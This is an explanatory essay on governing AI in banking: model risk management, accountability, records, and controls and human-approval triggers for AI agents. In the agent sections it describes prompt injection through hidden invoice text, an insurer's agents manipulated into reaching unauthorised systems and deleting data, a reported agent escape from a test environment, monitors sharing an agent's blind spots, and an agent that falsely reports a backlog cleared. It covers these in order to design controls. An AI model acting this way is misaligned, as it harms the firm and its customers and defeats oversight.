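The FCA answered the committee on 19 October 2026 with examples of good practice and areas for improvement. They include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the board decides how much risk the firm will take with AI, and senior managers own the risks in their own business areas from the design stage. They need not be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge what they are told. On this view,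 the head of lending answers for the lending model, which is more sensible than leaving it to operations.

National Law Review reports that, in the examples of poor practice, some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who governed them, so when a risk emerged, staff had no clear route for raising it or challenging a decision. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, and then could not document what they had done. By contrast, one firm used an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before launch, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*.

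The FCA has also warned that manual checks can give false comfort while faults in the model or its governance remain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). If reviewers keep correcting the same error, the firm should fix the model.

Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Most firms learn only from their own mistakes, and Knight Capital did not learn enough from its own, so this change would be valuable.

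It is less clear what a manager has to do to be safe. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, had asked the FCA to define "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight" more clearly, according to Brusnahan's *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*. The lawyer David Rundle thinks the October examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). A head of lending might test a model on 5,000 old applications and check its results every month, and an error might still harm customers for three weeks before the next check. The examples suggest that she behaved far better than a manager who tested nothing, but they don't show whether monthly checks were frequent enough.

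The lobby group TheCityUK found that some of its members wanted worked scenarios, while others wanted clarification only for clearly demonstrated problems. One argument for leaving the standard vague is that a precise rule would protect managers who complied with it, even if they had noticed a danger it did not cover.

### Three lines of defence

A head of lending cannot check a scoring model alone, and has reasons not to examine it closely if the model brings in business. Banks therefore divide control into three lines of defence. The first is the department that takes the risk, here lending. The second is the risk and compliance staff who challenge that department. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs.

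For the baker's loan, the lending department would choose the model and propose the 6% limit. A risk team would test the model and could refuse to approve it. Auditors might pick ten models and ask to see the tests, the objections and what happened to each one, but they would not recalculate her score.

The arrangement fails if each line relies on the others. Lenders may test less carefully because they expect the risk team to test again, while the risk team assumes that the lenders know their own product. It also fails if the second line lacks the rank to stop anything. The FCA wants these control functions to have the expertise to question AI and the authority to intervene, according to Mondaq.

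### How a bank keeps track of its models

Model risk management is the second line's routine for the models a bank relies on. It starts with an inventory of every model in use, listing its purpose, owner and known limits. Staff need this list to make sure every model is tested and to notice when one is used for a different purpose, such as when the marketing department uses a credit model to pick customers for an insurance offer. Lewis Silkin note that the FCA also encourages firms to keep such a list for AI agents.

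The bank then ranks its models by materiality, which US regulators judge by both how much business depends on a model and how important its purpose is. A model that scores £2 billion of loans needs far more scrutiny than one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch on Saturday.

Validation means testing whether a model works as intended, normally before the bank first uses it. Validators look at its design and data, and compare its forecasts with what happened. If a model gave 2,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default each, about 100 should default. With independent defaults, the typical deviation from that number would be

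√(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 10

so 130 defaults would be three times the typical deviation and hardly ever a matter of luck. Loans do not default independently, though, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. The bank should treat the 130 as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a bad model.

Monitoring repeats such comparisons while the model is in use, and would show if applicants, prices or the economy had changed since the tests.

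All of this depends on what regulators call effective challenge. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have the standing to get them fixed.

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how challenge can fall short. A trading unit in London introduced a new model of how much its portfolio could lose on a bad day. According to the bank's own task force, which reported in January 2013, a spreadsheet was meant to divide the difference between two rates by their average, but divided it by their sum:

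(a − b) ÷ (a + b) instead of (a − b) ÷ ((a + b) ÷ 2)

The sum is twice the average, so this halved the result and probably made the portfolio look much safer than it was. The bank's model reviewers had the expertise to see that staff were inviting mistakes by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, but they approved the model before this was fixed. They did so on the understanding that the unit would automate the process, but it did not. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion, though the model was only one of several causes.

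### The American guidance and its gap

JPMorgan's reviewers were working under SR 11-7, guidance that US regulators had issued in April 2011. It shaped model risk management around the world until the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the economics consultancy CRA, finds that the basic duties are much the same but the approach is less prescriptive, and each bank is expected to fit its controls to the materiality of its models.

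The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because, they said, such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They probably had a practical reason too. Validators test a credit model by comparing its forecasts with defaults, but an agent that requests documents, updates records and drafts a letter produces no single number to compare with outcomes.

A bank that replaces its scoring model with a language model moves the same lending decision out of the guidance, although it probably understands the new system less well. CRA adds that agents often contain traditional models, so the boundary between covered and excluded systems is blurred. The agencies still expect each bank's general risk management to provide suitable controls for the excluded systems.

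The guidance also excludes fixed rules, unless they rest on a statistical, economic or financial theory. Knight's router and the Post Office's Horizon both did great harm, but they were ordinary software and would not count as models.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the national bank regulator's version of SR 26-2, states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. Regulators can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can matter to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models.

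In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". In July CRA still described the request as planned. The request would only gather information, so guidance for these systems is unlikely soon.

The UK went further in its equivalent, SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority has applied to banks since May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do about a model's weaknesses. It also expects banks to apply relevant parts of the framework to important fixed rules, and to name a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. According to Breeden, the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI, and the Bank intended to build on them in 2026. Like the American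 guidance, SS1/23 sets expectations rather than binding rules, but if a British bank ignores it, a named person must explain why.

### Models the bank cannot open

A bank still answers to its customers and regulators when it relies on its vendor's assurances, as most firms in the UK survey did. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) reports that the FCA does not accept being unable to explain a system as an excuse for breaking the rules.

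American regulators accept that a supplier may withhold a model's code, data or method, but they still expect the bank to understand the model's design, data and performance. CRA considers this a demanding standard for small banks, which have little bargaining power with a large supplier, and suggests that they could share the testing.

A bank can learn a lot about a model without seeing how it works inside. It can run old applications through the model and compare the scores with whether the borrowers repaid, or with the scores of a simpler model of its own. It can also rerun a fixed set of files every week to catch changes the supplier has not mentioned. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 test files scored above the 6% limit last week and 340 do so today. If the files are typical, a lender with 10,000 applications a month would now refuse about 400 more people a month. The bank should also compare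 the scores file by file, because 90 files may have moved above the limit while 50 moved below it, and the totals would show only the net change of 40.

These tests would miss a fault that affects a kind of customer missing from the test files. They also don't give the bank the power to fix the faults it finds. According to Mondaq, the FCA recommends that firms negotiate a right to advance notice of model changes and keep an exit plan in case a supplier fails. National Law Review mentions a firm that had to redesign its product when its supplier retired the underlying model.

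A contract can require the supplier to repay the bank's losses, but only if the bank can prove what caused them. Regulators have few direct powers over suppliers. UK law lets the Treasury designate a firm as a critical third party, and regulators can then oversee the services it provides to the financial sector. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. By April, according to Breeden, the Treasury had designated none and was still gathering evidence. Even a designated supplier would answer mainly for failures that threaten the financial system, which would not include a model that wrongly refuses bakers.

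### Records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision

If the baker complains a year later, somebody who was not there will need more than a copy of the refusal letter to work out what happened.

| Record | Question it answers | What it might show for the baker |
|---|---|---|
| Data as the software received it | Were the facts right? | Sales halved for four months, with nothing about the roadworks |
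| Version of the model and its settings | Does the same file still give the same score? | The stored version gives 7% again |
| Rule that turned the score into a decision | Who chose the limit, and when? | The head of lending approved 6% in March |
| What the reviewer saw, did and wrote | Did a person weigh the case? | The officer saw only the score and confirmed after 50 seconds |
| Log of changes to the system | Could other customers have the same problem? | The supplier updated the model two days earlier |

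An investigator can use the third and fifth rows to find the people who set the limit and accepted the update. Without those rows, the file would name only the loan officer, who could be blamed for being the employee closest to the decision.

A bank has to keep fuller records for a language model than for a scoring model, because a language model's answers can vary and the supplier may have withdrawn the version the bank used by the time a customer complains. The bank has to save the exact instructions, the documents supplied to the model and its answer. Asking the model for its reasons later would produce a new text, which may have little to do with the original decision.

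Accountability also depends on who holds the records. The subpostmasters could not prove their case while Fujitsu had the logs, and an employee at Two Sigma could change models without approval. A sensible arrangement is to store a copy of the records that the people who run the system cannot edit, and to give an affected customer's expert access to it.

Keeping every record has risks, because bank statements are private and a thief could steal any stored copy. For a £12 card payment, it is probably enough to keep the amount, the rule applied and the result. A bank that refuses a business loan or closes an account should keep the full file for at least as long as the customer can complain or sue.

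### Can a responsible manager replace the reviewers?

Some officials and banks would like to rely less on people who check single decisions and more on an executive who answers for the whole process. Some evidence suggests that accountability makes people more careful. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000), participants did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much.

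But they were operating the system themselves, whereas a head of lending may never see a loan file. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of the wider research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that accountability helps only under certain conditions. People think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to justify their decision process to an audience whose views they do not know. If they learn this only afterwards, they tend to defend what they have already done. A regulator that asks to see a manager's tests before launch should therefore do more good than one that arrives after the harm.

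Evidence from finance is thinner. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the Senior Managers regime in 2020, nearly all survey respondents said the regime had improved behaviour. But they were describing themselves and their colleagues to their own regulator, and the survey did not count harmful decisions.

A fine may not be a strong deterrent either. If a manager would earn an extra £40,000 by launching a model three months early, and sees a 5% risk of an £80,000 fine, the expected fine is only £4,000. She probably fears losing her career more, but that also depends on somebody tracing the harm to her.

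A responsible manager has one large advantage over a reviewer, because she can look for a shared cause of errors without waiting for someone to appeal. Suppose that 300 of a lender's 500 wrongful refusals a year happen because the software misses maternity pay, and the other 200 have nothing in common. Reviewers who catch 40% of the wrongful refusals would reverse 200 each year. A manager who has staff check a sample of the input data could find the maternity pay error and prevent all 300 refusals with one correction. She would not prevent the other 200, because individual causes, such as roadworks outside an applicant's shop, would not show up in her statistics.

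The claim therefore holds for large numbers of small decisions that the firm can reverse, such as card payments or routine ledger entries, provided the manager has good measurements and the power to stop the system. Without these, the manager is another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not control. The claim fails for a refused business loan or a closed account, where the customer may know the decisive fact. Fining the head of lending would not help the baker, because the money would go to the state.

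## Can people stay in control of AI agents that act for a bank or its customers?

A head of lending who discovers a wrongly refused loan can usually still offer it. Mistakes by an AI agent can be harder to correct. The agent might read an email, look up a supplier, update a record and send money, and a manager who reads the result an hour later cannot always undo those actions.

### From one answer to hundreds of steps

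The Financial Stability Board notes in its June 2026 draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them. If an agent gets 99.9% of its steps right and a task takes 300 steps, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

Many of these errors do no harm. The agent may open the wrong folder, find nothing and try another. But a wrong digit in an account number can send a payment to a stranger.

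A person can hardly watch every step an agent takes. Suppose a bank's agent handles 2,000 invoices a month and takes 300 steps on each, or 600,000 steps in all. A person who spent five seconds checking each step would need 833 hours. The agent would also have to wait for each check, or she would see mistakes only after they had taken effect.

An agent's powers can also grow without anyone deciding that they should. PYMNTS quotes the Board's final report of October 2026, which warns that agents' capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. For example, a manager might let the invoice agent read the supplier register in March so that it can answer queries, and a colleague might let it correct mistakes there in June. Each change is reasonable, but the agent can now both enter a new bank account for a supplier and pay money into it, which the maker-checker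 rule is meant to stop any one clerk from doing.

### An agent that pays invoices

Say the bank uses this agent to pay its own suppliers, and a £3,200 invoice arrives from the firm that cleans its branches.

The agent needs its own identity before it opens the email. If it logs in as an accounts clerk, the records will show that the clerk paid the invoice, and the agent will have all her access. The Board's draft suggests giving each agent its own identifier. Some banks also list the tools each agent can use, and a few "certify" an agent for use within set boundaries. JPMorgan Chase, in its July 2026 response to the draft, adds that a bank should be able to tell who set an agent to work.

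The next control is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The agent has to read invoices, orders and the supplier register, but it does not need to open customers' accounts or edit the register. A bank can also grant access only while the agent is working on an invoice.

Narrow access matters because the invoice may be an attack. In a prompt injection, a criminal hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a false notice in white text on a white page that the cleaning firm has changed banks. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the Board's final report, in which a large life insurer found during testing that someone could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Better training may make agents harder to fool,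 but an agent that cannot edit the register cannot change the cleaning firm's account there even if it is fooled.

Value limits reduce the loss from attacks that get through. If the agent may pay up to £5,000 without approval, a criminal who learns this can send six invoices for £4,900 and collect £29,400. A second limit of £10,000 per supplier per week would stop the third invoice and reduce the loss to £9,800. The bank also needs a cap on the agent's total daily payments, because the criminal could get around the supplier limit by inventing more suppliers.

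An approval trigger is a condition under which the agent must stop and wait for a person. JPMorgan Chase suggests basing triggers on an action's consequences, sensitivity and effect outside the firm, and on whether the firm can reverse it. The invoice agent might have four triggers, shown here with invented numbers.

| Trigger | Invoices a month | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 40 | Finds out who ordered from the firm |
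| Changed bank details | 10 | Calls the supplier on a number already on file |
| Amount above £5,000 | 60 | Checks the order and confirms that the work was done |
| Invoice more than 2% above the order | 50 | Asks who agreed to the higher price |

If no invoice meets more than one condition, people review 160 of the 2,000. At ten minutes each, this takes about 27 hours, compared with 333 hours to review all 2,000.

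The agent should not judge whether a trigger applies. If hidden text causes it to treat the new account number as the old one, it will not request approval. A separate program should compare the number on the payment with the one in the register and hold the payment if they differ. JPMorgan Chase calls this runtime enforcement, because the check happens as the agent tries to act. The company advises banks not to assume that the agent, the documents it retrieves or the other agents it deals with are trustworthy.

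The Board's draft suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the transaction, and requiring one or two people to approve payments above a certain value. If a person had to carry out every transaction, the agent would prepare the £3,200 payment and a clerk would release it. But she would also have to release 1,840 routine payments a month, on top of the 160 that met a trigger, and would probably look closely at very few. For small payments to known suppliers, a payment program with fixed checks is likely to catch more problems than she would. She would do better to telephone the ten suppliers whose bank details have changed.

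Logs let the bank find out afterwards what happened. The draft suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and what it counted as success. Recording what the agent counted as success can expose a misunderstanding, such as marking the cleaning firm's invoice as settled because it has answered the firm's reminder. The logs can also show an agent opening customer records while it checks a cleaning bill. An agent's stated reasons may be wrong, so the payment system should keep its own record of what the agent did.

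Somebody also has to be able to stop the agent. If it has passed tasks to other agents, closing one program may not stop them all, so the bank should also withdraw their access. Stopping halfway can leave forty invoices paid but not recorded, so staff need a list of unfinished work and a way to pay suppliers by hand. The agent should sometimes stop itself. JPMorgan Chase wants banks to check whether an agent avoids making an error worse by trying again. If the payment system sends the £3,200 but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries three more times could pay £12,800 in total. A unique reference for each invoice would let the payment system refuse the duplicates.

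All of these controls work only if the agent cannot get around them. CNA reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An invoice agent with three or four tools has far fewer ways to get around its controls, but the bank should still have people try to break them before the agent handles real money, and again whenever its model or tools change.

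A bank that buys its agent from a supplier may be unable to do some of this. JPMorgan Chase wants policymakers to expect suppliers to maintain minimum controls and give their customers enough information. This would shift some of the work from banks to suppliers, which suits JPMorgan Chase but would probably help smaller banks more.

### The Financial Stability Board's two versions

In June the Board said one risk of agents is "the impracticality of real-time human monitoring of agent decisions as their use scales". It suggested boundaries and checkpoints instead. It also suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees" as agents spread through the firm.

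Comparing AI agents to employees has some use. New employees get a staff number, a manager and limited permissions, and they lose their access when they leave. Banks often fail to apply the same controls to software. But the comparison also encourages managers to expect common sense from an agent. A clerk told to clear the backlog by Friday knows not to reject every unread invoice. An agent might reject them all and report that the backlog is gone. A bank can also run a thousand copies of an agent, all making the same mistake, and the threat of dismissal won't deter any of them. JPMorgan Chase accepted controls that resemble those for employees but objected to the label.

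The final text of 15 October dropped the phrase. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the guidance, says the final text calls for firms to set specific, risk-based triggers for human approval. This was partly a change of emphasis, since the draft had already mentioned approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope.

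Triggers are a good way to handle the monitoring problem raised in the draft, because nobody has to watch 600,000 steps if the agent must wait for approval at the few that matter. But somebody has to think of each trigger in advance. None of the four triggers in the table would catch an agent that rejects every unread invoice, because rejecting an invoice involves no payment. The bank can partly solve this by listing what the agent may do alone and requiring approval for everything else, though this means more interruptions in the first months.

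### Singapore, India and FINRA

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that cover agents as well as other AI. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. An agent that pays invoices on its own would rate higher on reliance than one that prepares them for a clerk to pay, even if both run on the same model.

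In August 2024, India's central bank published draft principles for managing the risks of lenders' credit models. They would require a policy approved by the lender's board and independent validation of the models. These requirements suit a scoring model better than an agent that sends money. In August 2025, a committee appointed by the central bank went further. It recommended that firms have strong governance, including human oversight, before they deploy AI that can act independently in financial decisions, especially for medium- and high-risk uses.

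FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers in the United States, warned in its annual oversight report in December 2025 that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, and take so many steps that a firm cannot trace how they reached a result. It suggested that brokers consider where to involve a person, how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions. The report created no new rules, but brokers must already supervise their business, whatever technology they use.

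All three would let a low-risk agent work with little supervision, and none sets a figure above which a person must approve a payment. Leaving out a figure is sensible for a regulator, since £5,000 is a large invoice for a village credit union and a small one for a global bank. But a bank can follow the advice and still set its limit far too high.

### Should AI watch AI?

The Board's draft says that monitoring of agents may sometimes have to be continuous or done by AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* treats this as the draft's answer to the limits of human review at scale. The main argument for AI monitoring is that a second AI system could examine all 600,000 steps each month without tiring and pass a few hundred to staff.

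The objection is that the monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 harmful errors a month and the monitor catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all 20, it misses two. But if both systems use the same language model, and ten of the errors come from a misreading they share, the monitor misses those ten and one of the others. Its reports look just as reassuring when it misses 11 errors as when it misses two. Text that a criminal hides in an invoice can also fool both systems if the monitor reads the same invoice as the agent.

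People share blind spots too, as the three approvers of Citibank's payment on the Revlon loan did. The bank should therefore consider how independent the monitor is of the agent. Buying it from another supplier helps somewhat, although the two models may have learned from much the same text. Giving it different evidence probably helps more. A monitor that receives the order, the register and the payment, but never the text of the invoice, cannot be influenced by instructions hidden there. The Board similarly finds that testing models against each other is most helpful when the second model uses different data or methods. Where a fixed rule is enough, as for detecting a changed account number, the bank does not need a second AI.

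The bank should also have people check some of the invoices the monitor passed. If 11 errors remain each month and staff examine 100 of the passed invoices at random, the sample has about a 43% chance of including at least one error in any month, and a 97% chance over six months. These checks are too slow to catch a particular faulty payment in time, but they can reveal that the monitor is missing a type of error, provided staff recognise the error when they see it.

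A monitor that can stop payments also needs limits, because a fault could delay payments to every supplier at once. The draft also warns that agents may collude or interact in ways nobody anticipated, and adding a monitoring agent could increase that risk. AI monitoring still seems worthwhile for an agent that works at this scale, if it is used alongside hard limits and approval triggers. Removing those limits because a second AI is watching would be much riskier for the bank.

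### When the customer's agent buys the wrong thing

The baker may have an agent of her own. She tells it to keep a week's flour in stock and to buy from the cheapest seller. One night it orders 200 sacks instead of 20. The next month it pays £640 to a fake online shop.

If a business owner's AI agent orders 200 sacks of flour, ten times her usual amount, she will probably have to pay for them. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person knew about it at the time. A British court might well reach a similar result by looking at what she set the software up to do. UK consumer law usually gives people 14 days to change their minds about something they buy for their home, such as a sofa, but that right does not cover flour for a business. Her best hope is that the seller notices the unusual quantity and asks her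 about it.

Whether the customer or her bank bears the loss from the fake shop depends on what she authorised. UK law generally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not consent to. If she had given the agent permission, through her bank, to spend up to £800 a month with three named suppliers, the payment to the fake shop would be outside that permission and she would have a good claim to a refund. If she had given the agent her password instead, the bank might argue that she had consented to whatever it did, or that she had been grossly negligent.

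Reimbursement is less certain when an AI agent makes a fraudulent payment within the limits a customer has set. Under rules introduced in October 2024, UK banks must reimburse many customers whom a criminal has tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. If a customer let her agent choose any supplier and it paid a fake shop, the payment would be within the agent's authority, but the criminal would have deceived the software without her knowledge. The rules were written for people who are tricked, so a bank could dispute whether they cover her.

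American law protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. This protection generally does not cover transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave a card or password, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person under this rule. If it does, a consumer who gives an agent her card details could bear the loss from its mistakes.

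UK regulators hold that an organisation is responsible for the agents it deploys, but this settles who is responsible only if it is clear who deployed the agent. If the baker's bank supplied the agent, the bank deployed it. But she may have downloaded a general assistant from an AI company and connected it to her account herself. To deny responsibility, the company can then cite its terms of use, and the bank can cite her consent.

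One reasonable principle is that whoever could have prevented a loss most easily should bear it. The baker can set a budget and name her suppliers, but she cannot see hidden text on a website. The agent's developer can test for such text, and the banks can notice that the shop's account is two days old. Under this principle, she would pay for the flour if her instructions allowed the order, while the developer and the banks would share the loss from the fake shop. The UK reimbursement rules divide the cost between the sending and receiving banks and do not provide for an AI developer to pay a share.

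Banks can fairly object to covering all of an AI agent's losses, because they did not choose the agent, and they may block it if they have to. Customers who always get their money back also have less reason to set tight limits on the agent. But customers cannot inspect the software, and making them bear the losses would give its developers, who can inspect it, less reason to make it safe.

For any such rule to work, the bank must be able to tell the agent from the baker. An agent that shops at three in the morning can look like a thief to fraud software, and a thief could pretend to be her agent. JPMorgan Chase expects shared standards to be important for establishing who is acting, within what scope and with whose authorisation. With such a standard, the bank would know about the £800 limit and the three suppliers, and could refuse any payment outside them. If those limits are set only in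 the agent, a criminal who can manipulate the agent can also get past them.

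## How can an institution work out which decisions need a person?

A bank that makes a software agent wait for approval above £5,000 should base that threshold on how often the agent is wrong, how good the reviewer is and how much each kind of mistake costs. A short calculation combines these and settles many routine cases. The bank then needs to ask a few more questions about harm that the calculation misses.

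### When does a review pay for itself?

Reviewing a decision before it takes effect saves money on average if

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + c

On the left, p is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from an uncaught error. On the right, f is the rate at which she changes right decisions to wrong ones, M is the loss from each such change, and c is the cost of the review. The bank can estimate d and f by planting cases with known answers in her queue.

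Suppose the software is wrong 3% of the time. The reviewer catches 40% of its errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its right decisions, at a loss of £500 each time. Her review costs £6. The right side is then

0.97 × 0.02 × £500 + £6 = £15.70

If an uncaught error costs £2,000, the left side is 0.03 × 0.40 × £2,000 = £24, and the review is worth its cost. If an error costs £200, the left side is only £2.40, and the review isn't worth doing. The review breaks even when an error costs about £1,300.

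At £200 the review would lose money even if she worked for nothing, because her mistaken overrides alone cost £9.70 per case. To avoid this loss, the bank would need more accurate reviewers, rather than faster or cheaper ones, or would have to stop sending them such cases.

The bank could also send reviewers only the doubtful cases. If the software marks some of its decisions as uncertain and 15% of those are wrong, the break-even point for that group falls to about £240. This assumes that reviewers are as good at uncertain cases as at ordinary ones, which the bank should test.

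Better software has the opposite effect. If the overall error rate falls from 3% to 1%, reviewing the £2,000 decision brings in £8 and costs £15.90, and the break-even point rises to almost £4,000. The estimate also depends on how precisely the bank knows its reviewers' wrongful override rate. If tests show only that the rate is between 1% and 3.5%, the break-even point could be anywhere from £900 to £1,900. The bank can then confidently review £2,000 decisions and leave £200 ones alone, but it can't be sure whether to review decisions between £900 and £1,900.

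Customers seem to prefer a lower threshold for their own money. *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* (Bautzer, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey of 46,000 retail banking customers. Among those who used AI, 72% would let a banking agent carry out one financial task, but they would cap what it could approve alone at $500. The formula suggests this is sensible, because a customer knows what she meant to buy, so her catch rate is high, and checking a payment takes her a few seconds.

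### The cost of oversight

Human review is often the largest part of an agent's running costs. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, human oversight accounts for 70–75% of the variable costs of an agent doing a customer service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, often account for only 20–25%. The estimate comes from McKinsey's own experience and applies to one kind of work. Writing code, for example, uses far more tokens.

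On these figures, halving the time spent on review would cut the agent's running costs by more than a third, compared with little more than a tenth from halving the price of tokens. A manager who has to save money will therefore look first at cutting review. Bautzer reports that token spending could reach 20% of banks' total labour costs, partly because agents that communicate with each other use up tokens quickly. If token spending rises this way, review may become a smaller share of running costs even if the amount of review stays the same.

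McKinsey also notes that specialists and risk experts often do the oversight. This matters for c, because £6 buys ten minutes from someone who costs £36 an hour but only four from an expert who costs £90. If a bank switches to experts and keeps the £6 budget, its catch rate may fall.

### What the calculation misses

The formula treats each case separately. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions a month and each error costs £200. An error rate of 3% could mean 300 scattered errors a month. It could also mean 33 months without errors, followed by a month in which a faulty update makes all 10,000 decisions wrong and costs £2 million. The formula gives the same answer for both, but in the second situation the bank mainly needs somebody who notices the fault on the first morning and can stop the software.

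It also needs a figure for L, but some losses can't sensibly be given one. A mistaken £2,000 payment costs little if it goes to a regular supplier, who will return it, but the full £2,000 if it goes to a thief. If a bakery closes because its bank froze its account on payday, the harm can't be undone or reduced to a sensible figure. Banks can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a reversible action, such as holding a payment for an hour instead of refusing it.

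L may also include only the bank's financial losses, as the baker's 6% limit did. If it leaves out what a wrongly refused borrower loses, the bank will conclude from the formula that her case isn't worth reviewing. The law sometimes requires a review anyway.

The error rate comes from past cases, so it means little when new cases differ from those. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a bank that tested a machine-learning model and found that parts of it did not fully fit the conditions in which the bank would use it. The model was also complex and hard to assess. The bank postponed it and kept its existing non-AI model.

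Finally, the formula treats the reviewer's skill as fixed. If software handles the ordinary cases for three years and her catch rate drops from 40% to 25%, the value of reviewing the £2,000 decision falls from £24 to £15, just below the cost of the review. A bank can therefore end up with reviewers who are no longer worth paying, even if each step towards automation looked profitable.

### Questions to ask in order

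A firm can turn these gaps into questions and stop at the first "yes".

| Question | If yes |
|---|---|
| Are the cases unlike those on which the firm tested the software, or does the decision set an aim or a limit for others? | No automation: a person decides, and software may prepare the figures |
| Does the law require a person, or could a mistake cost somebody a home, a business or a right, or do serious damage that nobody can undo? | A person approves each case |
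| Does the cost test favour review? | A person approves each case |
| Could one fault affect many cases before a sample would reveal it? | Monitoring, with the power to stop the software |
| None of these | Software decides, and people check a random sample |

Familiarity comes first because the firm cannot estimate p without it. Rights come before the cost test because otherwise large enough savings on reviews could outweigh them.

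A firm should ask the questions about each action, not about a whole system. The same agent may collect documents, where checking a sample is enough, and recommend refusals, which a person should decide. The firm can also add a lighter control to a heavier one. For example, someone should monitor the totals even when a person reviews every loan, because a reviewer who sees loans one at a time may not notice that refusals have recently doubled.

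Where the question about rights leads to approval of each case, the reviewer needs the affected person's account and enough time to read it.

Whatever the result, the institution should also check whether staff could take over next week if the software failed. If they couldn't, they should decide some cases themselves, without seeing the software's answer.

In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB similarly proposes that a bank should be able to say which risk each human checkpoint reduces. Pan would judge this by customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. MongoDB has an interest in banks building more agents, but Pan accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely changes anything.

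### Three published schemes

The Financial Stability Board distinguishes an AI system's materiality from its risk. Materiality is the system's importance to a firm's survival, critical operations and legal duties. Risk depends on features that could cause harm, including the system's autonomy, its access to data, how easily the firm could replace it and whether human oversight is feasible. An agent that sorts documents may have low materiality but still be risky if it can open customers' records. According to InfoCom, the final guidance ties the intensity of oversight to materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability.

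These factors are sensible, but the Board doesn't rank or weight them, so two banks could use the same list and reach opposite conclusions about the same refund. This is probably unavoidable in guidance for every kind of financial firm, but it means each bank has to build its own method.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) offers a simpler rule, adapted from an engineering standard for medical devices. A firm rates the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high. The rating for consequence reflects how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and whether anyone would detect the error in time. A grid combines the two ratings into a level of risk. Low risks get human-on-the-loop oversight, medium to medium-high risks get human-in-the-loop, and the highest get human-in-command.

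The Financial Stability Board uses the last label, human-in-command, to mean that people set limits and do not review individual decisions. Kandikatla and Radeljić use it to mean almost the reverse. In their loan example, which scores high on both ratings, a loan officer or risk manager makes the final decision on each application. A bank that took the risk level from their grid and the definition from the Board would remove the reviewer from its riskiest decisions. Kandikatla and Radeljić also give credit approval as a typical case for human-in-the-loop a few pages earlier.

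The influence rating has a different problem, because it depends on the oversight the firm is trying to choose. Suppose a loan model has high influence and its errors have high consequences. The bank adds an officer who considers other evidence, so the model's influence falls to medium. The grid now gives a lower risk level, which requires less oversight. The Board's draft avoids this by separating inherent risk, assessed before any controls, from the residual risk that remains afterwards. The bank should use the inherent risk to decide whether it needs the officer.

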